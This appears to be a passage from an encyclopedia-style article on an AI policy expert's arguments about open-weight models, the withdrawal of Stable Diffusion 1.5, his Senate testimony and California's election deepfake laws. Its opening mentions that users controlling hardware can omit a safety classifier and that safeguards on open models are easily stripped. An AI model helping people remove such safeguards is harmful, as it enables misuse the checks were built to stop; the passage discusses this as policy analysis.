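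Newer safeguards have the same limitation. Anthropic runs a separate program, called a classifier, to block answers about biological weapons. But *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that a user who controls the hardware can leave the classifier out.

Harris then argues that a developer cannot recall a released model. His example is GPT-4chan, which its creator trained to imitate an internet forum notorious for hate speech. Users downloaded it more than 1,500 times before Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, took it down, and copies remained available elsewhere. Global Lives Project filmmakers had worried about losing control of their footage in the same way.

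Harris concluded that developers of open models should have the same duties and legal liability as other developers. He had first looked for rules specific to open models, but found that nearly all of them made sense for closed models too. Developers of closed models would find it easier to comply. He wanted developers to be liable for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and sites that host models to share some of that liability.

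The article makes 21 recommendations, including registration and licensing of powerful models, independent audits, watermarks in AI-generated content, identity checks on buyers of powerful AI hardware, and warnings to companies that sell custom DNA. The most drastic is a pause on all new open releases until developers meet the other requirements and make removing safeguards about as hard as training a similar model from scratch. Given how easily people removed safeguards by Harris's own account, few if any capable open models could have passed that test in 2023, so equal rules would have amounted to a near ban on releasing them.

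His suggested thresholds would also have covered many models far smaller than those at the frontier, because a model had to meet only one of three criteria to count as higher risk. The first was the use of more than 10^26 computing operations in training, which cost at least tens of millions of dollars. The other two were much lower, at more than $100,000 in training costs or more than 10 billion parameters.

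Harris did not oppose openness in general. He wrote that his students had contributed about 439,000 words to Wikipedia, and that developers should be free to release models they could show to be safe. He also proposed publicly funded AI infrastructure, so that access would not depend on a few companies. IEEE Spectrum published the same argument for engineers in January 2024. He was also one of 15 contributors to *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a study of how a model's risks change with the degree of access to it.

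### How much risk does openness add?

Supporters of open models reply that regulators should first establish how much risk openness adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote a *Science* paper on the subject, discussed this problem in Tech Brew's *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?* (2024). If existing tools give a criminal the same help, restricting open models would sacrifice competition and research for little gain in safety.

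Harris only partly answers this objection in his article. He gives nine reasons why open models are more dangerous, including the lack of monitoring and output limits. These reasons explain how openness could add to the harm, but he offers few measurements of how much it adds.

Harris's case against unsecured AI systems is probably stronger for some harms than for others. It is strongest for sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented, because a hosted service can refuse to make them and ban the user. On cyberattacks, he wrote that the FBI had reported people using unsecured systems to create malware. That is evidence of misuse, but it does not show that closed models would have been less useful to the attackers. Harris also called unsecured systems the best choice for bad actors in almost all cases, although he acknowledged that people can get around closed models' safeguards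 too, until the company fixes the weakness.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a different argument against an immediate ban. Closed models have been about six months ahead of open ones for several years, so their developers have time to discover a danger and prepare for it. The lead only helps if someone uses it to prepare, and some defenses take more than six months to build.

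### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Harris's most concrete intervention on open models concerned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company Runway created with funding from Stability AI. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in a public dataset used to train such models. Harris later told the Senate that the model was trained on thousands of such images. His higher figure may include suspected images as well as confirmed ones.

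In August 2024, while preparing an article on the subject, Harris asked the companies why the model was still available. A data scientist at the Integrity Institute had found that users downloaded it from Hugging Face more than six million times in a month. Days after Harris contacted Runway, the company removed the model from the site.

The resulting article, IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), calls the removal a "major triumph" that came "seemingly in response to our questions". According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway described it as a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. The timing makes it plausible that Harris's inquiry prompted or at least hastened the removal. But Runway was also under pressure from others. The Stanford report had been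 out for eight months, and its author was calling for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn. Harris was more careful in his Senate testimony three weeks later, saying that Runway had acted "perhaps in response to my outreach, perhaps not".

The removal did little to limit access to the model, which was still available on Civitai, another hosting site, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai said it would take the model down only with evidence of misuse. Harris told senators that people had since uploaded dozens more versions to Hugging Face. The episode supports his claim that nobody can recall an open model more than it supports the idea that public pressure can solve the problem.

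### Advice in Washington and Brussels

Senator Richard Blumenthal, introducing Harris at the Senate hearing, said Harris had advised the White House, Congress, the European Union, the United Nations, NATO and the California legislature. Such introductions usually rely on biographies that witnesses supply. In his December 2023 article, Harris wrote that he had recently met policymakers in Washington and Brussels, some of them directly involved in President Biden's executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act. He wrote that they seemed keenest to discuss how to regulate open models. He did not name them or identify any passage of either document that he had influenced.

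Neither government adopted his position in full. Biden's order started a public consultation on open-weight models, and Harris described his article as an early submission to it. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that ran the consultation, credited the models with "a wide spectrum of benefits". In July 2024 it recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open weights for now. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

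In Europe, Harris opposed the exemptions for open models that several companies sought. The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a compromise between his view and theirs. It excuses developers of open models from some documentation duties, unless a model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models.

### The Senate hearing

Harris's main message to the Senate in September 2024 was that voluntary rules do not work. As an example, he cited Facebook's 2018 attempt to make users' time on the platform "time well spent" by showing them fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok filled the gap, he said, and Facebook and Instagram were now trying to win users back with Reels, which are essentially the same kind of video.

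The example is debatable, partly because TikTok had other advantages. *The Wall Street Journal* also reported in 2021, based on documents Frances Haugen leaked, that Facebook's researchers had found the 2018 change rewarded angry posts. Harris also told the senators that TikTok was the only company he had seen hiring many trust and safety staff while others cut theirs.

He explained the companies' incentives with a story that he said people tell in at least two of the biggest technology firms. Runners are fleeing from a bear, which stands for regulators. The bear will eat only the slowest, so each runner only needs to be faster than one other. A company that believes this will spend just enough on safety to point to a competitor that is doing worse. If a law set the same minimum for every company, being better than the worst would no longer be enough.

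Above all, Harris called for AI companies to be liable for their products and to embed provenance data (information about where content came from) in whatever their systems generate. A visible label is the simplest kind, but anyone can crop it out of a picture. A hidden pattern of pixels is harder to remove. Companies can also store a digital fingerprint of each image in a database and check other images against it. When Senator John Kennedy asked what good licensing would do, Harris compared AI to law and medicine, in which people who violate their profession's code can lose the right to practice.

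The subcommittee's leaders, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley, had already proposed a framework with licensing, liability and watermarking, and Harris told them that it contained the key elements he would have recommended. They had also reached his conclusion about open models. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* quotes their letter warning Mark Zuckerberg that models like LLaMA, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". Harris's support as an insider was politically useful, but his own influence is hard to isolate because they already held these views.

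Congress did not act on AI in elections. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Shapanka describes campaigns preparing for the midterms with no federal rules and no consensus among the states.

Provenance rules have advanced further in Europe. By August 2026 Anthropic was watermarking its models' text to comply with the EU's AI Act. Masnick, Beadon and colleagues object in *deepfakes*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, that the burden falls mostly on people who use AI properly. Harris had conceded in 2023 that watermarking would probably never be foolproof.

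### The California deepfake laws

Harris told the senators that he had "helped craft" two California bills on election deepfakes. He worked on them for CITED, the technology and democracy project he advises. CITED sponsored both bills, which in California means that, as an outside group, it proposed them and worked to get them passed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them on September 17, 2024, the day Harris testified.

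AB 2839 prohibits anyone from knowingly distributing, with malice, election communications that contain "materially deceptive" content, such as deepfakes, in the 120 days before an election and in some cases for 60 days after it. Anyone who receives such content can sue for damages. AB 2655 requires large online platforms to block some deceptive election content, label other content and give Californians a way to report it. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, candidates, election officials and prosecutors can ask a court to make a platform comply.

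Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, sued the same day. Newsom had publicly denounced his parody campaign ad, in which an AI imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". On their case page, *Kohls v. Bonta*, Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute objected that AB 2839 let satirists publish deepfakes only with a label so large that it would not fit on his videos. They also argued that people would censor themselves because they could not tell what counted as "materially deceptive".

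California defended AB 2839 as a disclaimer requirement, not censorship. In the California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025), the state asked the court to rule in its favor without a trial. The law's main protections for speech were the requirement of malice and the option of a label. The best reason to label the video itself is that a voter who sees a convincing fake the night before an election may never see the correction.

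Judge John Mendez was not persuaded, and on October 2, 2024, 15 days after AB 2839 took effect, he temporarily blocked all of it except a part on audio. He called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Associated Press, 2024). He made the block permanent on August 29, 2025. Mendez agreed that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but found that the state had less restrictive ways to do it, such as fact-checking and replies from other speakers. He wrote that compulsory labels would "kill the joke" (Bloomberg Law, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’*, 2025). He also found the law too vague, partly because California could not say whether Kohls's video violated it.

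AB 2655 failed on other grounds. California had agreed not to enforce it during the case, and in August 2025 Mendez permanently barred the state from enforcing it against Elon Musk's social network X and the video platform Rumble. Mendez relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and did not decide the free-speech question. Better drafting would probably not have solved this, because a state cannot override federal law.

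California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026. The briefs concern AB 2655, and it is unclear whether the state is also trying to revive AB 2839. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, joined the case on the platforms' side. It argues that platforms cannot easily tell malicious deepfakes from satire, and that laws requiring them to act on complaints lead them to remove too much content.

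Harris had expected the obstacles to be in the legislature, but the two deepfake bills passed there despite lobbying, and a court struck them down. When Blumenthal asked him whether such protections would work at the federal level and whether he would add anything to the California law, Harris answered that some laws are harder for California to pass than for Congress, because the state had a budget deficit and is home to the technology industry. He said that lobbyists arrived at the last minute to replace "shall" with "may", which makes a duty optional, and that sponsors had to weaken their own bills several times to keep them from failing.

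He has continued to write articles about AI law, including one on California's laws with Drew Liebert of CITED and one for Just Security in 2026.

### Were the election warnings right?

Harris wrote in 2023 that AI-generated misinformation "could have catastrophic effects" on elections. He pointed to Slovakia, where a fake recording of a candidate discussing vote buying circulated shortly before a close election that year. He said the recording may have influenced the outcome, but nobody has shown that it did.

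In July 2025 the researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued that people had overestimated the effect of generative AI on the 2024 elections. Their argument counts against the more alarming predictions for 2024, including Harris's. It is weaker evidence about the threats he told the Senate were still to come, such as live audio deepfakes that could talk to millions of people at once. But it matters for laws like AB 2839, because a state has to show that the harm is serious enough to justify restricting political speech.
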